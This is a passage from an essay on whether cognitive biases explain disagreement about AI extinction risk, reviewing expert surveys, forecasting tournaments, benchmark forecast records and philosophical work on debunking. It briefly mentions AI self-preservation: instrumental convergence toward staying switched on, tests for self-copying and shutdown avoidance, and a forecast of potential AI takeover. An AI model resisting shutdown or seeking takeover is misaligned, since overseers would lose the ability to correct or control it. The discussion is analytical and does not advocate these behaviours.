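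Pronin and colleagues think this happens because people assume they see the world as it is. When somebody disagrees with them, they look for what has distorted that person's view, and they usually settle on a bias. *When disagreement gets ugly* (2008) describes how this can escalate. People who think their opponents are biased treat them more aggressively, which makes each side look even more biased to the other.

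Intelligence doesn't seem to protect people from the bias blind spot, the tendency to rate oneself as less biased than others. West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) found this blind spot for classic cognitive biases, and it was larger in people who did better on measures of cognitive ability and careful thinking. Its size was generally unrelated to how well people did on actual tests of bias. *The New Yorker* took the study to mean that clever people are more biased, but a LessWrong commenter on *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases* pointed out that, according to the study itself, most biases are weaker in people with more cognitive ability. So when an expert in either camp says that the other side is biased and he isn't, his intelligence is no reason to believe him.

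The blind spot may not be an error, though. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, ran two experiments with 1,057 people and found a blind spot for all 18 biases they tested. For the conjunction fallacy it was small, with people rating themselves at 4.50 out of 7 and others at 4.75. But such studies usually tell participants that people in general show a bias, then ask about the average person. It's sensible to answer that the average person shows it, since the researcher has just said so and has told participants nothing about themselves in particular.

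If this is what happens, participants should mostly agree that others are biased but vary more in how they rate themselves. Both predictions held. In the first experiment, 74% put others above the middle of the scale, but only about 50% put themselves there. An older result fits too. When the Stanford students in the first survey rated one of their parents, they didn't rate the parent as significantly more biased than themselves on any of the eight biases. They knew their parents as individuals and didn't have to rely on a statement about people in general.

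This explanation works less well for the pairs who took the fake test, since those students were judging a particular person whose rating they could see. But that experiment was small and had mixed results, so Mandel and colleagues may be right about most of the effect.

The explanation would make the participants more reasonable, but opponents' accounts of each other wouldn't be any more reliable as evidence. A writer who reads that people in general ignore warnings, and concludes that AI skeptics are ignoring one, is, like Mandel's participants, repeating a finding about people in general without learning anything about skeptics.

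### Experts who don't know the terms

Members of the two camps are a better source of evidence about what they believe than their opponents are. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed a survey to 1,090 people with experience in machine learning and received 111 responses, about two-thirds of them from academics. The respondents' beliefs formed two clusters. Respondents in one cluster saw AI as a tool that people can always switch off and whose risks others exaggerate. Those in the other thought that advanced AI will develop drives of its own and that researchers should worry about catastrophe.

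The least concerned people tended to be the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research. Of those surveyed, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. People who knew it better tended to agree less that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers. Familiarity made a bigger difference on another question. Among people who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than humans), 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

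Field suggests that some skepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it. Ignorance of an argument isn't a cognitive bias, so if Field is right, some people may be skeptical without having normalcy bias or finding AI risk absurd.

But worry could also lead people to become familiar with the concepts. People who worry about AI read about it, and some take jobs in AI safety, where they learn the vocabulary. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came through the Cambridge fellowship that supported Field's study. People can also hold an idea without knowing its name. About half of the respondents agreed that self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, but only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well.

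Field also gave participants a short text to read. For most of them, it was a warning about AI or other new technology. Their views shifted slightly toward concern, but not enough to show that the texts had any effect. If unfamiliarity were the main obstacle, introducing people to the argument should have changed their views more, although a few minutes' reading is a weak test.

Concerned participants were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine-learning concepts. A skeptic could therefore say that these participants worry because they don't understand how AI works, and would have the same kind of evidence that Field has about the skeptics. Anyone who accepts one explanation because of this survey should take the other seriously.

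The survey also shows that "two camps" is a simplification. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those figures add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements.

### Eight weeks of argument

*Why They Disagree*, a working paper, sorts opinions about AI risk from the Lex Fridman podcast by whether the disagreement is over definitions, facts, causes or moral values. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict the future, tried to locate the disagreement by having a group of skeptics argue with a group of people concerned about AI risk. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project, which ran for eight weeks in the spring of 2023.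 Most of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The table gives the median for each group.

| | Concerned group | Skeptical group |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 11 domain experts | 9 superforecasters and 2 domain experts |
| Time spent | 31 hours | 80 hours |
| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
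| Chance of AI that outperforms humans at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Chance that AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

The groups ended almost as far apart as they began, and many of those who changed their estimates said the arguments weren't the reason. The researchers found moderate evidence against the idea that the two sides had failed to understand each other, since each could summarize the other's arguments well. But a commenter on the results noticed that the skeptics' summary of the concerned group's position left out the claim that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right, which came first in the concerned group's own summary.

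These skeptics don't match the usual descriptions of their camp. They gave advanced AI a 90% chance of arriving this century, so they didn't dismiss it as absurd. They also put the chance of severe harm within a thousand years at 30%, and many of them found their own estimates of existential risk worryingly high, so they didn't assume that life would always go on as usual. The two groups' long-run figures are close partly because "severe harm" includes outcomes short of extinction, such as a major fall in population or widespread misery. The concerned group doesn't fit the charge of Pascal's mugging either, since its 20% estimate is not a tiny probability.

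Rosenberg and colleagues report that the skeptics and the concerned group disagreed about how soon AI will far surpass humans at everything, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. These disagreements rested on different starting points. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group began from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. These are the rival comparison classes that Narayanan and Kapoor and their critics argue about, and calling the first normalcy bias and the second availability bias doesn't help anyone choose between them.

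Normalcy bias could also explain why 80 hours of work hardly changed the skeptics' estimates, if it is strong enough to resist argument. But a large change could have been taken as a sign that they were overcoming the bias, so the explanation would fit either result.

The project did produce a fairer test, by having participants look for questions with answers due by 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The skeptics were mostly unmoved by theory but said that a real demonstration would raise their estimates, and the concerned group said that it would worry less if no such abilities appeared. The charge of normalcy bias will have much better support if the demonstration comes and the skeptics don't change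 their estimates, while skeptics can make a similar complaint if it doesn't come and the concerned group is just as worried. But neither group expected to move far. The researchers calculated that the answer to one of the top questions would close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap between typical members of the two groups.

Both groups also said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their peers changed their minds. That might be conformity or a reasonable use of other people's judgment.

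Some commentators on the results did look for bias. One argued that concerned people have more to lose by changing their minds, because if they are right they are among the most important people in history, whereas a superforecaster could raise an estimate to 2% without losing much. This is a claim about motives, and the symmetry principle requires asking about the skeptics' motives too. Superforecasters made their reputations by predicting events over a few years, and might not want to learn that their methods fail on the largest question they have been asked.

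The 22 participants are not typical of either camp. The researchers chose them because they disagreed strongly, and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, helped find the concerned group. The participants also finished in 2023, before most of the AI systems people now argue about were released.

### Measuring the bias itself

Field measured what experts know and believe, and Rosenberg and colleagues measured what forecasters predict. To find out whether a bias underlies these views, researchers would have to measure how prone each person is to the bias and compare that with the person's estimate of AI risk. In Mandel's second experiment, 404 people worked through problems designed to reveal six biases, including the conjunction fallacy, before rating themselves. A researcher could use similar problems and add a question about AI risk. If people who commit the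 conjunction fallacy gave higher estimates, skeptics would have some support for their charge, although a third factor, such as education, might explain both.

Rosenberg and colleagues suggest a study that would bear more directly on the two camps. Their concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the skeptics doubted that such arguments help much in forecasting. A commenter asked whether the concerned group trusts such arguments on most subjects or only on AI. If only on AI, that would look like special pleading for a conclusion they already liked, and skeptics would have found a real bias. Another commenter offered a more innocent reason, that people who predict a break with the past have to argue for it, while those who expect no break can point to the record. Researchers could give both groups long arguments about other subjects, including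 some with reassuring conclusions, and see who accepts them. They could also check whether people who trust such arguments make better or worse forecasts.

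## What forecasting records show about the direction of error

Published forecasts offer a test that is rougher but doesn't require measuring anyone's biases. Normalcy bias and the absurdity heuristic should both lead people to expect too little of AI, so forecasts of AI progress should be too slow if those errors dominate and too fast if the influence of vivid stories does. By late 2026, many predictions of AI's test scores, revenues and arrival dates could be checked this way, though forecasts of extinction cannot be.

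### Eighteen months of forecasts

In March 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd argued that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, and many people accused him of believing company hype. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that almost everyone, himself included, had expected too little progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since the developments they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

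Many of the forecasts come from LEAP, a panel in which the Forecasting Research Institute asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public the same questions. Todd joined the panel in August 2025. One question was about FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems with answers a computer can check.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
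| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

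Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most of the panel's, so most of the others missed by more.

Todd checks whether each outcome was higher or lower than forecast and, for his own formal forecasts, whether it fell within the range he gave. Three outcomes did, and the other two forecasts were much too slow. He doesn't use a logarithmic score or any other rule that would penalize overconfidence. He also wrote in October, when many of the forecasts still had until the end of December. We can call a forecast too slow as soon as AI overtakes it, but not too fast until its deadline passes. (Todd's own guess of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue may turn out to be too fast.) The early date therefore biases the count toward slow forecasts, although it can't explain a score of 94% where he expected 32%.

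Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who foresaw AI's progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus had called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". His dismissal looks like an example of the absurdity heuristic, but it is one remark, and people remember it because it turned out to be wrong.

You can get the opposite result by choosing different forecasts. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most prominent public predictions about AI. Of the five it had settled by September, one came true and the other four had set dates that were too early. One of those four was Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction that it was "completely obvious" AI would do radiologists' work better than they could within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement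 of radiologists*, Hinton now says that he meant only the reading of images, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

The other three misses came from heads of AI companies, the one group that Todd also found too optimistic, so the two records are consistent. But predictions that become famous are usually bold, and bold predictions about technology tend to give dates that are too early. A panel that answers the same questions whether or not its answers are exciting gives a better idea of what people in general expect.

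### The tournament of 2022

Superforecasters had underestimated the pace of AI progress before. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters to predict events related to AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and to try to persuade one another. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of 172 questions that had been settled. Superforecasters had given a 7.2% chance to the score that language models went on to reach on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and a 2.3% chance to an AI performing at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Across four questions like these, they gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, while experts gave them 24.6%.

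If those four outcomes were independent, the chance that all would happen would be about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' figures. But faster progress in language models drove all four. If they were bound to happen together, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, so the four misses about AI may count for little more than a single miss.

The same forecasters overestimated progress in green technology. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, compared with forecasts of $4.50 and $3.50. A general reluctance to believe that the world will change should have led them to underestimate progress in hydrogen as well as AI.

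Individual forecasters also failed to beat a formula that always predicts no change, which is close to pure normalcy bias. The formula did well partly because many questions were about things that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen. Expecting little change can therefore work well on most questions and still be a mistake on AI.

Superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's impact between the summer of 2025 and the next spring, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans is a 10. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, about twice the rise among experts, who went from 7.86 to 8.06, while the public's ratings barely changed. The median expert gave an 80% chance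 that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and expected this in 2050 if it happens at all, compared with 2047 for superforecasters. To meet the definition, an AI must outperform 90% of professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical, at no more than five times the cost.

The panel's forecasts may still be too slow. The panel also predicted the length of the software tasks that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long they take a human expert. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 hours for superforecasters. Before the survey closed in May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, with more than seven months of the year left.

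By Joe Carlsmith's consistency test, a group has probably held its estimates too low if it keeps raising them after progress it should have expected. The superforecasters fit that description better than the other groups discussed here, though even in 2026 there was no large shift upward. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15% raised their estimate of AI's impact by more than a point on the scale and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

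### Forecasts by people who fear the worst

If films and vivid scenarios have inflated concerned writers' expectations, their forecasts should be the ones that run too fast. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* comes close to testing this. It scores 421 people, most of whom heard about the survey through a newsletter and social media posts on AI. Three quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every job would lead to something as bad as human extinction. These were their median forecasts for the end of 2025:

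| Question | At the time | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after a new model) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Fixing real software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | 55% (72% after the same model) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Simple tasks on a computer (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybersecurity contests (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
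| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The worried forecasters were right about mathematics, too low on three questions and too high on two. One of their high forecasts was about how soon the public would start to worry, which some of them had expected to result from job losses and fears about safety. They were fairly accurate about what AI could do, and their errors there were more often underestimates.

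"AI 2027" is a harder case because its timetable was so fast. In February, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that the world was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. For example, the scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-Bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best score was 74.5%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the pace estimate to 70–90%. It also acknowledged that China had not merged its AI projects as the scenario described, and that the largest error was in predicting the level of public attention.

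By November the authors thought they had been too slow in one important respect. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that this puts AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given such an acceleration less than a 4% chance.

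The AI 2027 forecasters grade their own work, which is a reason for caution, though they gave themselves only 65%. Their dates have also moved both later and earlier. In January 2026 several newspapers reported that they had pushed back their date for the end of the world. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* answers that 2027 had been their single most likely year, not the year by which they gave even odds. When they published the scenario in April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's even-odds date for artificial general intelligence was 2028 and Eli Lifland's was 2031. By January 2026 these had moved to the end of 2030 and to 2035, so the newspapers were right that the forecasts had become later. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved their dates for the automation of coding about a year and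 a half earlier, because AI had become good at coding faster than they expected. In November, all the authors forecast that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed its development.

People who respond to news would be expected to reverse direction like this. Lifland's older record looks worse. In 2021 his date was 2060, and he then moved it earlier five times in a row, most recently in April 2025. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all five going in the same direction would be 1 in 16, so he had probably been giving the evidence too little weight. He says that in 2021 he assumed people in AI and AI safety were biased toward early dates, or joined the field because they believed in them. He discounted their forecasts because of this bias explanation, and over the next four years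 his own forecast moved toward theirs.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's early forecasts are the best evidence for the skeptics. *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites his 1999 forecast, made when he was about 20, that transformative nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010" and cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he wrote that his institute's AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, though he called this a guess that depended on funding. In a 2008 debate he imagined a small team making the breakthrough with little computing power. Progress has instead taken enormous amounts of computing power and data.

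The post deliberately collects bad forecasts, and says a complete list would make a better impression. Yudkowsky has also disowned what he wrote before 2003. But the nanotechnology forecast is one of the few extinction predictions with a date, and that date has passed. It also closely resembled his present view of AI in predicting that a new technology would very probably kill everyone soon.

The other well-known early date has not yet passed. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay, predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's eight major predictions as on track, four as undecided, and one as clearly wrong, the claim that freely available models would fade.

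### Other reasons for being slow

Most of the panels and surveys underestimated how fast AI would progress, as concerned writers would expect if normalcy bias or the absurdity heuristic were at work. But worried forecasters made the same error. The AI Futures Project, which clearly doesn't assume that life will go on as usual, gave less than a 4% chance to an acceleration that it now thinks has happened. The 421 worried forecasters underestimated revenue by almost half. Something other than normalcy bias must therefore be able to produce forecasts that are too slow.

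Old information may explain part of the error. The survey gave the companies' current revenue as $4.7 billion, but its figure for OpenAI dated from August 2024, and by December the true total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion implies growth of 3.4 times. The same growth from the correct starting figure would have given about $22 billion, which removes 40% of the error. Epoch AI attributes most of the rest to extraordinary growth in sales at OpenAI and Anthropic.

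Many respondents thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on the cybersecurity test because of the scrutiny that would follow. They misjudged what companies would publish, which is different from underestimating AI.

Todd gives two reasons why his forecasts underestimated AI progress. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and early in 2025 he couldn't tell whether that would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. This was ordinary caution, and it would have looked wise if progress had slowed. He also misjudged how scores rise. On the curve he describes, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, but he had thought of it as more like going from 10% to 12%. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and his later forecasts were more accurate. Learning how scores rise was enough to improve his forecasts, without his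 having to overcome a reluctance to believe in disaster.

Forecasts that predict progress too early can also have more than one cause. The head of an AI company who promises great things within six months may have a vivid imagination, but he also needs to attract investors.

### Speed and danger

Even if a bias did make skeptics underestimate how fast AI capabilities would advance, they could still be right about the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute compared its tournament forecasters' accuracy on settled short-run questions with their beliefs about long-term risks, including extinction, and found that all the correlations were close to zero.

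The 2026 panel also treated the speed of AI progress and its danger as separate questions. Superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's impact more than any other group, yet 70% of them expected its effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 42% of the public. Todd and most other forecasters also correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. That supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that a technology can improve much faster than it changes the economy.

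Epoch AI's survey contains the closest thing to a settled forecast of danger. OpenAI rates its models by how much they could help someone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The worried forecasters gave a 30% chance that the rating would rise from "medium" to "high" in 2025, and it did. Many had not expected models to be much help to people without expertise. A skeptic who thought such help was decades away now needs a different argument, but a model can be rated "high" without anyone having used it to make a weapon.

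The speed of AI progress matters more for skeptics who were reassured by expecting it to be slow. Anyone who thought there was no need to worry because AI wouldn't solve a famous mathematical problem until the 2050s has lost that reason. These test scores don't affect the view that advanced AI would be easy to control, because none of them measures that.

A few years without a catastrophe provide almost no evidence about whether forecasts of one are accurate. At the end of the 2023 disagreement project, the concerned group put the probability of catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. Spread evenly over the remaining 77 years, that is about 0.3% a year, or 1% for the three and a half years since, so even this group's forecast made a catastrophe by now very unlikely.

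Some concerned writers now make predictions that can be checked much sooner. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential takeover by AI within six to 12 months. Because Christiano called the takeover only "potential", he would not be proved wrong if nothing had happened by November 2027. Lifland and colleagues' forecast is easier to score. They give a 35–65% chance, depending on the author, that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

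## When a bias explanation counts against a belief

Some of these forecasts can be checked within a year or two, but readers can't wait until 2100 to decide whom to believe about extinction. Three writers who have themselves explained other people's beliefs by bias warn against deciding by asking which camp is biased and siding with the other.

### Three warnings

In the 2006 chapter, immediately after listing biases that might stop people from acting on an existential risk, Yudkowsky warned that any true idea that makes you uncomfortable will seem to fit the pattern of at least one psychological error. If so, finding an error that fits is only weak evidence against the idea, because you would have found one even if the idea were true. He advised readers who suspect such an error to start with the factual mistakes it has led to, and argued that the psychology doesn't matter if there are none.

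Yudkowsky gave the example of a novel in which an asteroid destroys modern civilization. A critic might call the book a symptom of its author's inability to cope with a complex society. The critic could be right about the author, but anyone who wants the yearly probability of an asteroid strike has to study astronomy and the historical record. Yudkowsky thought psychology was tempting because a little of it lets people join arguments on subjects they know nothing about.

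The list and the warning are compatible. Yudkowsky's list explains why people don't act on a risk that he assumes is real, and it makes sense to look for the causes of a mistake once you know it is one. Later writers who use the same list to answer someone who doubts the risk are assuming that the risk is real, which is what they need to show.

Yudkowsky also worried that learning about biases could make people reason worse. He described experiments in which Charles Taber and Milton Lodge gave students arguments for and against gun control and affirmative action. The students put more effort into attacking the arguments they disagreed with than the ones they agreed with, and those who knew the most about politics tended to do this more. Someone who has just read about normalcy bias or the availability heuristic has one more way to attack an unwelcome argument.

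The computer scientist Andrew Ng thinks warnings of human extinction from AI owe more to science fiction than to science. Most of his Halloween 2024 letter in The Batch, *The Psychology of AI Doom*, is about why well-informed people would make them. He says companies can use the fear to win regulations that burden their competitors, and entrepreneurs can use it to impress investors, since a technology able to destroy the world would seem very valuable. Others get attention or sell help with complying with the new rules. Ng adds one cognitive bias, the pressure people feel to stay consistent with their past statements. He has seen people make a mild warning, receive praise for it and become more alarmist over time.

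Ng then says that because any particular person's motives are "hard to guess", he usually argues about a policy's effects rather than its supporters' motives. He also says that his own sympathies are with AI developers and open-source software.

Ng's letter shows why the advice is good. He assumes that the dangers are unrealistic and goes straight to explaining why people believe in them. The consistency bias would also fit Ng. He had written the previous Halloween that exaggerated fears of AI do real harm, so he too had an earlier statement to live up to. This doesn't show that he holds that view only to stay consistent, but the people he describes could make the same defense.

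Scott Alexander gives the fullest account of how bias arguments go wrong in *Caution On Bias Arguments* (Slate Star Codex, 2019). He says you can find a bias behind any opinion. People might favor colonies on the moon because of science fiction or Boeing's lobbying, and oppose them out of an "innate hominid preference for lush green forests". People also make up biases on the spot. If you say that anti-technology populism makes voters want to regulate technology companies, you may have discovered a bias, or you may only have found a rude name for wanting regulation. In arguments about AI, "doomerism" and "denial" can also be just rude names for the views they are meant to explain.

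Another difficulty is that the people with the most at stake often know the most. Alexander imagines a plumber and a teacher debating a pay cut for teachers. The teacher has more to lose but also knows more about teaching, so you can call her an expert if you agree with her and self-interested if you don't. Employees of AI companies are in the same position, since they know the systems best and often own shares in the companies. A skeptic of AI risk can dismiss their warnings as marketing, and a writer worried about the risk can dismiss their reassurances as greed. Both can cite the employees who agree with them as authorities.

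A person accused of bias can't do much with the accusation either. When someone asks Alexander whether he holds an opinion only because of his upbringing, he introspects, finds that the opinion still seems right, and doesn't know what to do next.

Alexander allows some exceptions. He thinks it is fair to point out a bias if the listener doesn't know about it, such as that a drug's manufacturer ran the study supporting it. It is also fair if you can quantify the bias or suggest a less biased source, such as a laboratory with no ties to the manufacturer. He thinks bias arguments are most useful when people apply them to themselves. He suspects that he is biased against communism because many communists he met were nasty to him, so he reads communist books.

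### Bulverism

In a 1941 essay, the novelist C. S. Lewis mocked the habit of assuming that someone is wrong and then explaining how he became so silly. He called it "Bulverism", after its imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver. Lewis wrote that you must "show that a man is wrong before you start explaining why" (reprinted in Futility Closet, 2023). He compared this to checking a sum. You can only find out whether the answer is right by working through it, not by speculating about what the person who did it was hoping for. If you find a mistake, you can then look for its psychological cause.

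Bulverism is close to the genetic fallacy, which is accepting or rejecting a claim solely because of where it came from. Someone who rejects an argument about AI because it first appeared on an amateur's blog commits the genetic fallacy. A Bulverist also claims to explain what is wrong with the amateur.

Lewis also complained that the Bulverist tries to show "that the other man has causes and not reasons" and that his own side has only reasons. All beliefs have causes, Lewis wrote, but some of those causes are reasons. A reader quotes the passage in a comment on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017). Bloor's symmetry principle forbids historians from making a similar distinction between two sides.

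Lewis's rule works well for arithmetic, because anyone can redo the calculation. The rule is harder to follow when you have to take somebody's word. You can't rerun an AI company's safety tests or see how a forecaster arrived at 10%, so it matters who is speaking. If a tobacco company announces that its cigarettes are harmless, it is reasonable to trust the claim less even before anyone has proved it wrong.

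### Ballantyne on debunking

In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (2015), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne uses "debunking" to mean discounting what someone says by attributing a bias to them. He thinks we can't do without it, because most of what we believe comes from other people and nobody has time to check it all.

Debunking starts from what Ballantyne calls the Bias Premise, that a person is biased about a question, and ends with the Debunking Conclusion, that we have reason to put less confidence in what that person says about it. He sees no great difficulty in this step, since a biased person is to some degree unreliable, even when they happen to be right. The hard part is finding a good reason to accept the Bias Premise.

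Ballantyne rejects the most tempting reason for thinking an opponent is biased, because it would let you dismiss anyone, including people who know much more than you do. On this reasoning, you are right, so she is wrong, and she must be biased because she has the same evidence, is just as clever and hasn't merely slipped. This also breaks a rule defended in David Christensen's *Disagreement, Question-Begging, and Epistemic Self-Criticism* (2011), that you should judge an opponent's reliability without relying on your own reasoning about the question in dispute.

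You might instead point to evidence so strong that only a biased person could resist it. Some members of the Flat Earth Society are clever and know about the photographs from space, yet still think the Earth is flat. Ballantyne accepts that one can debunk them. But he thinks few of the disagreements we care about involve evidence that strong, and neither camp has such evidence about how dangerous advanced AI will be.

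Ballantyne takes a more widely useful case from Christensen. At a contest for high-school musicians, you are convinced that Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man next to you thinks the opposite, and then you learn that he is Aksel's father. You can discount his opinion without relying on your own view of how the two of them played. Ballantyne breaks the reasoning into premises:

1. Some factor, here fatherhood, tends to bias judgments on this question.
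2. The factor is present in this person's case.
3. We know of nothing that would counteract it.
4. We have looked properly for such a thing.

He adds the fourth because the third is too easy to satisfy. Aksel's father might be a professional contest judge trained to avoid favoritism, and you won't know that if you never ask.

Each premise is harder to establish in the AI dispute. Everyone knows how fathers judge their children's playing, but nobody has shown that seeing *The Terminator* biases a computer scientist's estimate of extinction risk. Our everyday theories about the sources of bias are not very reliable, and Ballantyne cites an experiment in which people overestimated how biased others would be.

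The second premise requires us to interpret behavior, and we tend to explain other people's behavior by their character and overlook their circumstances. If a professor brushes off a question about extinction, we might conclude that she is in denial, but she may just have a class to teach in two minutes.

People seldom look for evidence in their opponents' favor on the last two premises. Superforecasters, for example, have practice at avoiding the assumption that nothing will change, and Yudkowsky wrote an essay against arguing from fiction. Neither fact proves that the person escaped the bias, but anyone who accuses them of it should take that fact into account.

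Another argument for the Bias Premise relies on self-knowledge. The philosopher Richard Fumerton thinks he knows himself better than a great many other academics know themselves, so when they disagree with him about politics or philosophy, he suspects that they are biased. He admits that this risks making him sound "like a bit of a jerk". Ballantyne admires his honesty but finds the reasoning weak, because people who have the bias blind spot also feel unbiased.

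He compares the situation to flying a small plane above 10,000 feet, where lack of oxygen can ruin a pilot's judgment while she feels well. Early in the twentieth century, two scientists shut themselves in a steel chamber to see how low an air pressure they could tolerate for an hour. Onlookers noticed that they had turned blue and could hardly stand, and let the air back in. The scientists' notes from then contain the barely legible complaint "some bastard has turned tap". A pilot who knows about this effect should doubt her fuel calculations until an instrument shows that she has enough oxygen. Rechecking them won't help, because she would be relying on the same impaired judgment.

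There is no such instrument for bias. Psychologists recommend arguing against your own first judgment, but the harder people try to think of opposing reasons, the more convinced they sometimes become that they were right.

Ballantyne concludes that debunking is reasonable less often than we think. It is reasonable in the cases of Aksel's father and of climate scientists paid by oil companies. In harder cases we usually can't tell whether the bias is ours or our opponent's, so the disagreement should make us less confident. Deans and journal editors recuse themselves from decisions they might not judge fairly. Ballantyne would like an equivalent for beliefs, but he doesn't know how it would work.

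If he is right, the participants in the 2023 forecasting project should have ended up closer together than 20% and 0.12%, unless they had a better reason than bias for discounting each other's views. But some philosophers hold that a person who has reasoned well may stay confident even when an equally able opponent disagrees.

Bernáth and Tőzsér (2021), in *The biased nature of philosophical beliefs in the light of peer disagreement*, go further than Ballantyne. They consider two leading experts who disagree despite having the same evidence, ability and resistance to bias. Something must explain the disagreement, and since it can't be evidence or skill, it must be something like a wish or a temperament, which makes both experts equally biased. Bernáth and Tőzsér find the premises hard to deny but don't accept the conclusion, partly because other experts would dispute it, and by the argument's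 own reasoning that would be a reason to doubt it.

They count any influence as a bias if it isn't evidence and doesn't help weigh evidence, and they include intellectual boldness. This definition seems to fit part of the AI dispute, in which some forecasters trust long theoretical arguments and others don't. But the two camps don't have the same evidence. Many of the machine-learning experts Field surveyed had not heard of ideas that researchers concerned about AI risk rely on.

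### Biased by definition

In *Bias*, the philosopher Thomas Kelly (2022) seems at first to take the other side. He argues that rationality often requires us to believe that people who disagree with us are biased, even if we know nothing about their psychology or how they reached their view.

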